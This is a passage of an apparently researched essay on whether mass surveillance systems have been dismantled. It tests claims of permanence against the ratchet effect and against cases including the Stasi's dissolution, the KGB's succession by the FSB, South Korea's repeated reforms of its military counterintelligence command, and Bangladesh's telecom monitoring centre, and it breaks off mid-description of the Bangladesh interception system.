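# Have mass surveillance systems ever been dismantled, and what made it possible?

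## The claim that surveillance is permanent, and how to test it

Several states, including democracies and countries whose dictatorships had just collapsed, have closed mass surveillance systems, but usually part of the system remained or another body took over the work. Public exposure, a change of government, a court ruling, an expiry date written into a law, or some mixture of these made the closures possible.

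Many people who study or oppose surveillance do not expect it to be dismantled. In 1975 Senator Frank Church, then investigating the US intelligence agencies, warned that the National Security Agency's interception technology could carry the country over an "abyss from which there is no return". Salon (2012) quoted him and added that the country had crossed it long ago. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then a United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, made a broader claim in the first months of Covid-19. She said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pandemic dilemma* that governments rarely roll back emergency powers and that "they essentially become permanent additions to the legal architecture of the state".

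People still believe this. Stateline's *How 9/11 changed the way America surveils its citizens* (2026) gathered similar judgments for the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks. David Viola, who teaches at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, said that the institutions tying local police to federal agencies are "going nowhere, for better or worse". But the article also mentions in passing that some of the most sweeping powers in the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law Congress passed in autumn 2001, later expired or shrank. Both statements can be true because they concern different parts of one system.

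### What counts as mass surveillance, and as its end

Mass surveillance is monitoring that gathers data on large numbers of people, most of whom are not individually suspected of anything. In its explainer *Mass surveillance*, the campaign group Privacy International also defines the term by the absence of reasonable suspicion.

Intelligence officials tend to dislike the term "mass surveillance". Timothy Edgar, who spent seven years as a privacy official inside the US government, reports in *Beyond Snowden* (2017) that his colleagues objected to it for lumping together two practices. One is bulk collection, which gathers whole sets of records without first picking out a person, number or account. The other is surveillance of a large number of chosen targets. (One court order covered more than 100,000 foreign targets.) They also thought the term unfair, since the NSA collects masses of data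 only to find terrorists and other legitimate targets. Edgar agrees that the NSA is nothing like the secret police of a dictatorship, but he uses the term anyway, as a plain description of how much the agency collects about ordinary people. His usage is practical for comparing countries because it leaves open whether a given system is lawful, useful or sinister.

A surveillance system has five parts: legal authority, organisation and staff, collection equipment, stored data, and tools for analysis. Each can end while the others continue. For example, if a city council repeals an ordinance that allowed the police to film every main street, the legal authority ends, but the cameras and stored footage may remain.

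| Part | In the invented city | How it could outlast the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The ordinance | The police fall back on an older, more general power |
| Organisation and staff | A unit of twelve officers | The unit moves to another department under a new name |
| Collection equipment | 400 cameras | The cameras stay on their poles to count traffic |
| Stored data | Ninety days of recordings | A contractor or a neighbouring force keeps copies |
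| Tools for analysis | Software that finds faces and number plates | The police run it on footage from shops |

The council could truthfully announce that it had ended the programme, but a resident who still saw the same cameras could reasonably doubt it. A third council could restart the programme with one vote. If the city had instead scrapped the cameras and erased the recordings but kept the ordinance, restarting the programme would take money and time but no debate.

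A system therefore counts as "dismantled" here only if all five parts have ended and it has no successor system, meaning a programme, agency or supplier that has taken over its work. In other cases, it is more exact to name the parts that ended than to argue over whether the system "really" ended.

### Why surveillance might last

The best-known general argument for permanence is the ratchet effect, which the economic historian Robert Higgs set out in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that state powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. One measure he gives in *Government Growth* is American government spending, which was 7.5 per cent of national output in 1913 and 12.1 per cent in 1920, after the First World War. He also distinguishes the size of government from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power to coerce, since the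 three can grow at different speeds. New York City's rent controls, for example, were left over from the Second World War and lasted for decades while costing the state little.

The ratchet describes growth that is only partly reversed, so people who cite it as proof that nothing ever ends have misread it. Suppose a postal censor opens 100 letters a week before a war, 1,000 during it and 300 afterwards. The censor has given up more than three-quarters of the increase but still opens three times as many letters as before. Higgs himself writes that governments reversed much of their wartime growth. Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes the loss of American privacy after 2001 in a similar way, as one that took years to reverse even in part. Econlib, an economics website, also counts the surveillance state built after the September 11 attacks as a 21st-century ratchet.

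Economists objected that some crises had no lasting effect on spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers that the most important legacies are institutional and ideological. Wartime service gave a generation of American lawyers and professors contacts, habits and a taste for power that they took back to civilian life. He adds that a hypothesis need not fit every country and period to be worth holding. That is reasonable for a historian, but it makes the ratchet hypothesis hard to refute, because closing a programme does not count against it and, if the legacy can consist of attitudes, almost any later expansion can be taken as support.

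Money is part of what would drive such a ratchet in surveillance. An agency that has bought equipment and trained its staff is reluctant to write both off, even though spending that can't be recovered, which economists call a sunk cost, logically shouldn't affect decisions about the future. Jessica Katzenstein, an anthropologist who studies American police, told Stateline that it becomes very difficult to make officers give up tools once they have them and feel a need for them. Contracts also commit agencies to future spending. Live Science's *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities* cites the ten-year, $8 million agreement that Johnson City, Tennessee, signed with the camera company Flock in 2025. A council that takes office in 2029 will inherit about six years of it, unless the contract allows an early exit.

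Agencies also defend their budgets. The political scientist Theodore Lowi wrote that "once an agency is established, its resources favor its own survival". In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy*, Givens (2013) applies the point to anti-terrorism laws, arguing that going back to how things were before would put an agency's personnel, money and political support at risk. His other reasons why such laws last include that they may work, that they are useful against threats other than the original one, and that it is hard to repeal anything in a democracy.

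Fear of blame may be the strongest of these forces. Givens imagines a legislator who leads the repeal of an anti-terrorism law a week before an attack. Even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack, the public will remember who "turned off the alarm system". A legislator who keeps a useless law runs no comparable risk. Obama acknowledged in *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs* (2014) that intelligence staff face the same pressure. They know that after another big attack Congress and the press will ask why they "failed to connect the dots", and he admitted that everyone responsible for national security has an "inevitable bias" towards collecting more information.

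These incentives can change, though. Contracts run out, and a court that strikes down a programme spares legislators the blame. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, changes the incentives more directly, because nobody has to lead a repeal. Givens thinks letting a provision lapse does politicians almost no harm, but he also recounts how both Republican and Democratic administrations renewed the parts of the Patriot Act that were due to expire.

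In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's programmes, including one that gathered metadata on Verizon customers' calls (such as who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said). In the interview in which he identified himself, available in Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*, he said that "the only thing that restricts the activities of the surveillance state is policy". He warned that a future leader would cite a new threat and "flip the switch", and that the public could do nothing to oppose the resulting "turnkey tyranny". He also pointed out that stored records let an agency go back through years of an innocent person's life once somebody suspects them.

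Snowden argues that the danger lasts as long as the equipment, data and trained staff exist and only a rule limits their use, even if nobody is abusing the system today or running it at full strength. If he is right, destroying data or equipment reduces the danger most, and repealing a law reduces it least. Edgar takes the warning seriously but disputes its despair. Snowden had said his greatest fear was that nothing would change, but within four years Congress had replaced the phone-records programme, outside lawyers were arguing for privacy before the secret surveillance court, and the government was publishing figures it used to guard closely. Edgar still concludes that a leader bent on tyranny would find the system far too easy to use.

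### Doubts about the general case

Some legal scholars reject the ratchet altogether. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticise the view that courts should enforce the constitution as strictly in an emergency as at any other time, which is often based on the fear of lasting damage. Givens quotes them as calling ratchet explanations "methodologically suspect" because these seldom include a mechanism that stops powers from shrinking again, and where they do, it is unclear that the outcome is bad. The incentives above go some way towards supplying a mechanism, but they do not show that it always keeps powers from shrinking.

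*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that of 426 US federal agencies created from 1946 onwards, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's own text gives 62. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. Lewis attributes most of the gap to Kaufman's sample, which left out every agency created after 1923 and terminated before 1973, and so favoured durable ones. Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination in Lewis's data, as agencies were at greater risk once their opponents held Congress or the White House.

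This is good evidence that agencies are not immortal, but much weaker evidence about surveillance. Lewis's list covers the whole federal government, down to offices with no separate budget line, and he notes that large agencies and those created by statute are harder to abolish. He also counted an agency as terminated if it had lost its name, location and function, even if staff and some of its duties continued elsewhere. The functions of terminated agencies usually did move elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. In the terms used for the invented city, the organisation ended and a successor appeared.

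### Three claims in one

"Surveillance never goes away" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave another afloat.

Taken literally, the claim means that surveillance systems never end. This is a claim of lock-in, a state of affairs so well protected against change that it could last indefinitely. One well-documented system that lost all five parts and had no successor would refute it. A system that lost only two or three parts would not, but it would show that the protection against change is incomplete.

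A more cautious version of the claim is that surveillance systems end only when a regime falls. "Regime" here has to mean the whole system of rule, because if every lost election counted, the claim would rule out very little. Evidence against it would be a legislature, court or cabinet that closed its own state's system while the constitution stayed in force. A revolution that left the secret police in place would show that collapse is not always enough to end surveillance, but it would not refute the claim, which is only that collapse is necessary.

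The hardest version of the claim to test is that surveillance systems end but come back. Some form of surveillance exists everywhere, so it is always possible to point to a later programme and call it the old one's return. To make the claim refutable, a later programme should count as a return only if it collects much the same data about much the same people for a similar purpose, or if it took over the old system's staff, records or software. A closure followed by years without such a successor would be evidence against the claim. A closure from the 1990s is stronger evidence than one from last year, because a successor has had more time to appear.

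Testing all three requires well-documented systems of different kinds. The nine cases and groups of cases that follow range from the Stasi, the East German secret police, to Section 702, a major US surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026. They include security agencies, a cancelled Pentagon research programme, national databases, pandemic apps and AI systems that cities or companies switched off. Some are failed reversals, in which the surveillance continued under a new name. Leaving those out would repeat Kaufman's error in the opposite direction, by looking only at systems that ended. Even with them, the selection leans towards systems that somebody tried to end, so it can show that a reversal is possible and how one came about, but not how often surveillance systems end.

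## East Germany: the end of the Stasi, 1989 to 1992

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was the secret police of the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state that governed East Germany from 1949 to 1990. It also spied abroad and investigated political crimes. Its officers called it the "shield and sword" of the ruling Socialist Unity Party. The ministry employed about 91,000 people in early November 1989 and had no employees left by the end of March 1990.

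### The system in 1989

The Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informal collaborators, who reported secretly under cover names, according to the BStU, the federal agency that kept the Stasi's records until 2021. According to *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012), the Stasi had one employee for every 180 East Germans, while the KGB, its Soviet equivalent, had one for every 595 Soviet citizens.

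The number of informers is less certain. Szigeti gives a range of 110,000 to 189,000 and explains that the same person could appear in several registers. The GDR government's first public figures, from January 1990, were lower, at 85,000 staff and 109,000 informers. In an extract reprinted in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Runder Tisch und der Sturm auf die Stasi-Zentrale*, the historian Walter Süß explains why. The staff figure left out more than 5,000 people, including officers on special assignments and informers on full-time pay. The informer figure left out people who lent the Stasi their flats for secret meetings.

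The Stasi collected most of its information by hand. Richard Popplewell notes in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (1992) that in the city of Erfurt it opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted on an average day. Officers opened the letters in post office rooms that postal workers could not enter. They also secretly searched flats and bugged rooms and telephones. Few ordinary East Germans had a telephone, so according to Jedlitschka the taps mainly picked up international calls and the calls of people such as diplomats.

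The central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Some had only been through a routine security check, while others had files of more than a hundred volumes. The BStU puts the surviving paper at 111 kilometres of files and 41 million index cards, from about 5,700 indexes. The Stasi also used computers, first from the West German company Siemens and later East German replacements. Local analysis units passed the names of suspected opponents to a central database of persons.

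The law did little to restrain the Stasi, whose real authority came from the ruling party. The GDR's constitution guaranteed civil rights, but the Stasi still monitored mail and telephone calls, and nobody could take it to court.

### From the shredding order to the occupations

On 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, Erich Mielke, minister for state security since 1957, gave the order that started the destruction of records. He told local offices only to thin out their stock of internal regulations and move files to regional offices, which were easier to defend. But according to *Stasi raus*, a collection of documents from Germany's Federal Archives, the order led to a wave of burning, shredding and pulping. Nobody knows how much the officers destroyed. In December, the department for passport control and tourism alone recorded that paper mills had pulped about 173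 tonnes of its material and that another 37 tonnes were waiting.

On 17 November the new head of government, Hans Modrow, renamed the ministry the Office for National Security. He placed it under himself instead of the party leader and appointed Wolfgang Schwanitz, one of Mielke's deputies, to run it. The work hardly changed. The regional chief in Dresden reported to Schwanitz that 80 to 85 per cent of his informers were willing to carry on, and that he had placed 80 to 100 of them in the new opposition movements, some in leading positions.

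On the morning of 4 December 1989, a Stasi officer confirmed on Berlin radio that his colleagues were destroying files. In Erfurt that day, a group of women demanded entry to the Stasi's regional office. One of them was the artist Gabriele Stötzer, who had spent a year in prison for a political protest. She recalls in DW's *Stasi secret police, 35 years on* (2025) that the women told the mayor in advance what they were going to do and asked the public prosecutor to seal the rooms. She argued to the officers that she and her friends owned the files kept on them.

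Other citizens entered the offices in Suhl, Rostock and Leipzig on the same day, and occupations spread to every region within days. In Leipzig, about 50 people held the key points of the building, and the Stasi's situation report described the office as unable to act. In Suhl, where 3,000 people had gathered, the guards admitted fifteen and used an irritant spray and a water hose on others who climbed the gate. Visitors to the small office in Klötze asked to see the torture chamber and, according to the deputy head's notes, were disappointed by the furnishings.

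In most occupations, a few representatives inspected the building, a prosecutor sealed the safes and archive rooms, and citizens then kept watch alongside the police. The activists called this a "security partnership". It kept the occupations largely peaceful, but it also gave officials chances to hide who was responsible for what and to keep destroying files, as the Bundesarchiv points out.

### The successor service that never opened

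Representatives of the old regime and the opposition met on 7 December for the first session of the Central Round Table, a forum set up to supervise the government until free elections. They voted unanimously to close the security office and stop the destruction at once. That same day, Modrow had ordered officials to destroy "unlawfully created" documents under state supervision. He withdrew the order the next day after protests from many regions.

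On 14 December the cabinet agreed to abolish the office and replace it with separate domestic and foreign services. The domestic service was to have about 10,000 people and the foreign one 4,000, according to Stasi Mediathek, the records archive's online collection. Together they would have had roughly 15 per cent of the old staff. A government spokesman said the GDR would keep a security apparatus "like every other country", according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Scraps Agency in Charge of Hated Secret Police*. The opposition would accept a service only if it worked exclusively against foreign enemies.

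Modrow made a serious attempt to create a successor. He put one Stasi general, Heinz Engelhardt, in charge of both winding up the old office and building the new domestic service. A report from the office's situation centre on 21 December listed Halle, Erfurt and Schwerin as regions where officers could still build up intelligence structures. According to the same report, 14,573 people had been dismissed by then, of whom 10,552 had found work in the wider economy and 4,021 had moved to customs or passport control at the border. The Stasi had always supplied the GDR's passport inspectors, so some of these people may have been doing much the same work for a new employer.

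To justify the new services, Stasi leaders pointed to right-wing extremism and terrorism. But by January factories were protesting against having to employ former officers, and the size of the officers' severance payments had caused a public row. The opposition walked out of the Round Table on 8 January. Four days later Modrow promised to put off the domestic service until after the elections.

On the morning of 15 January, the East German government gave the Round Table its first detailed account of the Stasi. The Stasi had owned 124,593 pistols and still had 32,500 people on its payroll. Its Berlin headquarters was still working, which annoyed the citizens' committees that had closed the regional offices. The day before, the committees had decided to occupy the headquarters without waiting for the Berlin activists.

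Their delegates rang at the entrance at about two in the afternoon, and the guards let them in. Expecting an occupation, the office's leaders had told most staff to leave by midday and kept back two to four people from each unit to answer questions. Meanwhile, about 50,000 demonstrators were gathering outside for a rally called by New Forum, the largest of the new opposition groups. DW quotes a leaflet asking them to bring lime and bricks to wall up the entrances symbolically.

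At about five o'clock the gates opened, and many people later suspected that Stasi officers had opened them as a provocation. Süß rejects this. He says the crowd was pressing so hard against the steel gate that Martin Montag, a Catholic priest negotiating inside for the Suhl committee, feared for people's lives and told a policeman to open it. New Forum's stewards outside knew nothing about it. Süß concedes that individual officers may have smashed some of the furniture, but he finds little sign of a plan by their leaders, who were trying to avoid escalation.

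On 18 January Modrow ordered Engelhardt to dissolve the office in all its branches. The order also covered the planned domestic service, and the government gave up the foreign one.

### Former officers as liquidators

The committees now controlled buildings full of records that they could not easily navigate. About 600 former Stasi employees helped the Berlin citizens' committee process the headquarters archive, according to a committee member whom Popplewell interviewed in May 1990. Relations were fairly cordial, apparently because the officers were angry mostly at the party, which they accused of betraying them.

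In February the government set up a dissolution committee of its own, with 261 staff. Many came from the state apparatus or the Stasi, and only a minority from the citizens' committees. Its head, Günter Eichhorn, had been a Stasi informer for several years, though this was not known at the time (Stasi Mediathek, *Beschluss über weitere Maßnahmen zur Auflösung des ehemaligen Amtes für Nationale Sicherheit*).

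This dependence on insiders allowed some officers to hide money or cover their tracks, and secret Stasi properties passed into private hands. Between October 1989 and March 1990, 700 to 800 million East German marks were withdrawn from Stasi accounts, which Süß attributes to employees' savings and severance pay, not to slush funds. Still, the citizens' committees tracked down hundreds of hidden bases and switched off listening devices, according to *The Stasi must go*, an online account of the revolution. All remaining staff had been dismissed by 31 March. Süß describes officers carrying out one last order by queuing for hours to collect their dismissal papers.

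### Whether to destroy the files

Opponents of the Stasi disagreed about whether to destroy its files. A file on a private citizen could be misused for as long as it existed, but it was also evidence of what the state had done to that person. Destroying the files would protect both people's privacy and the officers and informers who had invaded it.

On 19 February 1990 the Round Table decided to have the Stasi's electronic storage media destroyed, to protect personal rights and prevent misuse. Jedlitschka calls the order "fateful" and dates it to a cabinet resolution a week later. Activists nevertheless saved around 20,000 disks, tapes and other devices.

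The foreign intelligence branch had even more freedom to destroy its records. On 23 February the authorities allowed it to dissolve itself, and its remaining staff destroyed nearly all its files. But some of the information survived. In 1998 German archivists reconstructed the structure of a Stasi database listing the material each foreign agent had supplied. The US Central Intelligence Agency had somehow acquired microfilm of the branch's card indexes, and in 2000 and 2001 it gave the archivists about 300,000 sets of data from them, known as the Rosenholz files.

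Deciding what to do with the paper files took longer. The government elected in March 1990 at first wanted to keep them only for legal proceedings. Some politicians feared that wider access would lead to abuse and poison relations between people. Others argued that victims needed the files to clear their names. One speaker warned the Volkskammer (1990), the East German parliament, that destroying history could have deadly consequences for democracy. On 24 August the parliament voted almost unanimously for a law that gave people a right to see their own files and kept the records in the regions.

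West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl, however, wanted the files kept locked away, and Popplewell notes that his government at first insisted on taking them to the federal archives in Koblenz. Just before signing the unification treaty on 31 August, it conceded that they would stay in the east. But the treaty left out the new East German law. On 4 September activists occupied the Berlin headquarters again, and some went on hunger strike. Arno Polzin, who took part, told DW of a fear that West German secret services might get at the files before East Germans could read them. Two weeks later the two governments supplemented the treaty with an agreement that preserved the law's main purpose and required the parliament of united Germany to take up the matter immediately.

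The Stasi Records Act of December 1991, which is still in force, gives people access to what the Stasi collected about them. It also allows historical research and checks on people in public jobs. People who read their own files can learn the real names of the informers who reported on them, but archivists black out information about other victims. Nobody can simply ask whether a neighbour was an informer.

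The first citizens read their Stasi files on 2 January 1992. Public employers can also ask the agency that holds the files about certain staff. By about 2016, the agency had received more than three million applications and handled over 1.7 million requests for checks on public employees, according to a Bundestag research note. The Stasi historian Knabe (2019) writes that nothing comparable had existed anywhere before.

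The preserved files therefore remained in use. Information the Stasi had gathered, much of it unlawfully, affected whether people could hold public jobs, although the checks were meant to identify those who had worked for the Stasi, not those it had watched. A law prevents wider use of the files, and Snowden's warning about systems restrained only by policy applies to that law in principle.

The Stasi Records Act has outlasted the agency created to apply it. The records passed to the Federal Archives on 17 June 2021, but the Act still governs access to them instead of the general archive law. Hollmann (2020), the archives' president, told a parliamentary committee before the move that a new paragraph would ensure this. About 1,300 people work with the records today, according to the Federal Archives' *Tasks and Structure*. Part of their work is reassembling torn documents. Soutschek (2025)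 reports in *From scraps of paper to mountains of files* that more than 1.7 million sheets and index cards have been pieced together so far.

### What was left

| Part | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The office's legal existence, in January 1990 | Nothing |
| Organisation and staff | All employment, by 31 March 1990 | Some former officers in customs and border posts |
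| Collection equipment | Listening devices and postal control; other bodies took over buildings and vehicles | Scattered items, including a recording studio near Berlin that nobody checked until 2005 |
| Stored data | Most computer records, nearly all foreign intelligence files and an unknown share of the rest | 111 kilometres of files, open under the Stasi Records Act |
| Tools for analysis | The working databases | Card indexes that archivists still use to find people |

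By the strict definition, the Stasi was not completely dismantled, because much of its data and some of its finding tools survive. They survive because its opponents fought to keep them, and the people the Stasi watched can now read what it recorded about them. Nobody has used the data or tools to resume the surveillance. West Germany's domestic intelligence service extended its work to the east after unification, but it was an existing and far smaller agency and did not take over the Stasi's apparatus. The Stasi has had no successor for more than three decades, which is strong evidence against the claim that surveillance systems always come back.

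### Why it ended

Mass protest best explains the sequence. The government tried to save the Stasi by renaming it, then shrinking it, and finally delaying. Each concession followed an occupation of buildings or a walkout by the opposition. The September occupation also led to concessions on the unification treaty. Protesters sealed archives and found hidden bases, which no decree would have achieved by itself.

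But Soviet tanks had crushed mass protests in 1953. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had let reform go ahead in Poland and Hungary. The East German leaders saw his policies as a threat to their monopoly of power, as Horsch writes in a study of the Stasi's dissolution in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz. The loss of Soviet backing made it much harder to save the regime by force, but it does not explain why the protesters targeted the Stasi in particular, or why they refused a smaller version of it. The Soviet state collapsed in 1991, yet most of the KGB carried on under new names.

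The officers had weapons and could still have fired on the crowds, and an order to the Leipzig Stasi in mid-October 1989 had mentioned possible violence. Jedlitschka attributes their restraint to paralysis among the leadership. He thinks the Stasi's information system worked extremely well to the end, but ageing party leaders did not act on its reports or set clear goals, and the officers lost direction. Popplewell thinks the reports were part of the problem, since the Stasi shared the party's ideology and gave it a distorted picture of society. One former analyst recalled that each level condensed the reports from below until headquarters no longer saw the original information. Jedlitschka and Popplewell differ on the quality of the intelligence, but neither attributes the GDR's fall to collecting too little of it.

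Reunification came too late to explain the closure. Modrow, a communist, ordered the final dissolution in January 1990, two months before the free election and almost nine months before the GDR ceased to exist on 3 October. This is a weak counterexample to the claim that surveillance ends only when a regime falls, because his regime was already falling and he gave up the Stasi to try to steady it. Reunification did remove any later chance of reviving the service. Modrow had at first promised only to wait until after the election before reviving it, and an independent GDR might well have decided in 1991 or 1992 that it needed a domestic intelligence service, with thousands of trained, unemployed officers available to staff it.

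## Russia, South Korea and Bangladesh: agencies abolished and replaced

The Stasi's officers lost their jobs within five months, and nobody rehired them to resume surveillance. Governments in Russia, South Korea and Bangladesh also abolished surveillance agencies after political upheavals, but each created new bodies that took over much of the work.

### Russia: from the KGB to the FSB

The KGB, the Soviet Committee for State Security, spied abroad, hunted foreign spies at home, guarded the borders and the country's leaders, protected government communications and watched the population for dissent. Vadim Bakatin, its last chairman, said it had about 480,000 people in 1991, including some 220,000 border troops.

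In August 1991 Vladimir Kryuchkov, Bakatin's predecessor as KGB chairman, helped lead a coup against Gorbachev, which collapsed within three days. On the night of 22 August a crowd outside the KGB's Moscow headquarters watched a crane remove the statue of Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the Soviet secret police. East Germans had occupied Stasi offices in Erfurt and Berlin, but nobody occupied the KGB headquarters, so the officers kept control of their offices and files.

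Gorbachev appointed Bakatin, a former interior minister, the next day. Bakatin believed that the danger came from concentrating so much power in one organisation, so he broke up the KGB. Foreign intelligence, the border troops, government communications and the bodyguards became separate services. In December he also gave the American ambassador the plans of the listening devices the KGB had built into the new US embassy in Moscow. Many officers considered this treason. They argued that foreign spies were still active after the coup and that Russia still needed a service to catch them. Bakatin lost his post after about four months, when the Soviet Union dissolved.

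Russian president Boris Yeltsin's reform of the KGB changed its structure much more than its staff. In January 1992 he put its domestic departments into a Ministry of Security. In December 1993 he abolished the ministry, declaring that the whole line of agencies since 1917 had proved impossible to reform, and then set up a counterintelligence service with many of the same people. That service became the Federal Security Service, or FSB, in April 1995. Galina Starovoitova, a liberal member of parliament, had proposed in 1992 to bar former KGB officers and senior party officials from public posts for a time, but parliament never passed her bill. In 1998 Yeltsin made Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer for about 16 years, director of the FSB. As president in 2003, Putin returned the border guards and part of the communications agency to the FSB, but foreign intelligence has remained separate.

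Days after the coup, Yeltsin ordered the KGB to hand its records to the state archives, but the security services kept most of them. A 1991 law let victims of political repression and their relatives see the victims' case files. A 1992 law made informers' identities a state secret, so Russians, unlike East Germans, could not find out who had reported on them.

In the mid-1990s the security service began to build a new interception system called SORM, a Russian abbreviation for "system of operational-investigative measures". It started with telephones and from 1998 also covered the internet. Each telephone company or internet provider has to install equipment that connects its network to an FSB office, and usually has to pay for it. An officer there enters a number or an account and receives the communications directly. The law requires a court order, but the officer does not have to show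 it to the company, and the company cannot tell whom the FSB is monitoring.

Roman Zakharov, an editor from St Petersburg, challenged the system at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2015 the court ruled unanimously in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* that the system violated the right to private life, partly because direct access made it easy for officers to bypass the courts. The following year Russia's parliament instead expanded surveillance, requiring telecommunications companies to store the content of messages and calls for up to six months and metadata for three years.

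Russia is the clearest example of a surveillance system that came back. The FSB took over staff, files and duties from the KGB and then acquired far better equipment. The fall of a regime may therefore not be enough to end surveillance. The Soviet Communist Party lost power as completely as East Germany's ruling party, but no citizens' committee took charge of the KGB's buildings, and no larger democratic state absorbed Russia.

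### South Korea: the same command under four names

South Korea was already a democracy all three times it tried to reform its military counterintelligence agency. The armed forces set up the agency in 1977 as the Military Security Command. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that its formal job was to conduct counterintelligence and investigate security breaches, but that it also gathered intelligence on military personnel, and those in power often used it against political opponents. Chun Doo-hwan commanded the agency when he led a coup in December 1979.

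In October 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a conscript who had deserted from the command, revealed that it kept files on about 1,300 civilians. They included the opposition politicians Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, who both later became president, and the Catholic cardinal Kim Sou-hwan. President Roh Tae-woo, who had once led the command, dismissed the defence minister and the commander. In January 1991 the agency was renamed the Defense Security Command but kept its main duties.

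The second reform, in 2018, went further. Investigators had found that the command had spied on the families of people who died when the Sewol ferry sank in 2014. It had also drafted a plan for martial law in early 2017, while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, dissolved the command. Its replacement, the Defense Security Support Command, opened that September with about 30 per cent fewer staff, and its founding decree banned political activity and spying on civilians. In 2022 the government of Yoon Suk Yeol renamed it the Defense Counterintelligence Command, and the next year the government widened the command's duties.

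On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law, which the National Assembly voted down within hours. Bahk reports that the command, on Yoon's orders, sent personnel to the National Election Commission to look into claims of election fraud that far-right groups had spread. It also supported plans to detain politicians. Prosecutors indicted its commander, Yeo In-hyung, on charges related to insurrection, and investigators have since examined whether the command drew up plans for a joint investigative headquarters before martial law was declared. The 2018 reform had banned political activity but left counterintelligence, security inspections and criminal investigation in one organisation, which Yoon could still use.

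The third reform divided these functions. Early plans were for two new bodies, but the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced three on 10 June 2026. The command closed on 31 July.

| Function of the old command | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counterintelligence, protection of defence technology, cybersecurity | Moved to a new Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters |
| Security inspections, vetting, protection of classified information | Moved to a new Defense Security Support Group |
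| Investigation of espionage and leaks of military secrets | Moved to a National Security Investigation Group under the ministry's investigation headquarters |
| Joint investigations under martial law | Moved to the same investigation headquarters |
| Monitoring morale and collecting personal information on service members | Abolished |
| Gathering information unrelated to military intelligence | Abolished |

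The command came closest to mass surveillance in its monitoring of service members. In The Korea Times' *Reforming the shadows*, the retired lieutenant general Chun In-bum describes reports on where selected officers had been, whom they had met and when they arrived at and left their offices. The command compiled these reports on colonels monthly and on generals weekly, evidently choosing officers by rank, whether or not it suspected them of anything. The new bodies are not supposed to compile such reports.

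Chun thinks this is a mistake. He says officers behaved more carefully because they knew about the reports, so ending them will lead to more corruption and misconduct. He also argues that the command's main purpose is to prevent coups and that abolishing it will leave the president exposed. He doubts it was as dysfunctional as its critics claim, because it survived several liberal presidents.

South Korea needs counterintelligence because it is still formally at war with North Korea, and the 2026 reform keeps that function. But Chun's argument about coups is hard to reconcile with the command's history. Its commander led the 1979 coup, and in 2024 it helped the president impose martial law. Having the command report directly to the president, as Chun proposes, would not have prevented the latter. The command also did not survive every liberal government untouched, since Moon formally dissolved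 it. Its survival may show only that successive presidents found it useful.

The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Republic of Korea Has Completed the Reorganization of Its Military Counterintelligence* (2026) concludes that the change is unlikely to weaken South Korea's counterintelligence. It describes the new arrangement as a system of checks and balances. The counterintelligence headquarters can no longer conduct full criminal investigations. Ahn also promised an external inspector general, a compliance committee of civilian experts and regular reports to the National Assembly.

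There are still reasons to be cautious. The new headquarters is in Gwacheon, the city near Seoul where the old command was based. Its head, Major General Pyon Mu Sam, was the command's last acting commander and oversaw its dissolution, much as one Stasi general was supposed to wind up the old service and build a new one. The ministry's announcements covered duties and units, but not what would happen to the reports already on file. According to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*, the legal basis is a presidential decree, so a later president could change it much as Yoon changed the 2018 arrangement. The weakness of that reform took six years to become obvious, and the new bodies are only four months old.

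So far, South Korea has ended one kind of monitoring but kept most of the organisation that did it. It did this under the same constitution, after an impeachment and an ordinary election. This is some evidence that a functioning democracy can cut back a security agency, but the earlier reforms suggest that renaming an agency does not necessarily change what it does.

### Bangladesh: what the monitoring centre could do

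In Bangladesh the surveillance depended much more on equipment. The National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre, or NTMC, began under military intelligence in 2008 and became a separate agency under the home ministry in 2014, according to Channel i Online's *Is the government still eavesdropping on citizens’ phones?* (2025). Its powers came mainly from section 97(Ka), which parliament added to the telecommunications law in 2006. The Global Network Initiative (2017), an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and campaigners, said the section let the government authorise agencies to record or collect information about any subscriber on grounds of national security or public order. The police, two intelligence agencies and the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit, were connected to the centre. *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025), from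 the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a description of their access to the centre's information as "extensive and unchecked".

By 2022 the NTMC had bought the components of an integrated lawful interception system (ILIS). In August 2025 The Daily Star (2025), a Dhaka newspaper, published details from the contract, worth about 5.5 billion taka, with the American company Yaana Technologies and its British subsidiary. The contract lists ten components. One collects all internet communication at the national gateways and exchanges. Another lets agencies monitor any person's communications on every connected network from a single control point. A "unified target profiling system" combines what the others have intercepted and works out a person's contacts, movements and habits. Other components analyse call records and locate phones, and an "active intrusion system" can secretly copy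 the contents of a target's device, so encryption offers no protection.

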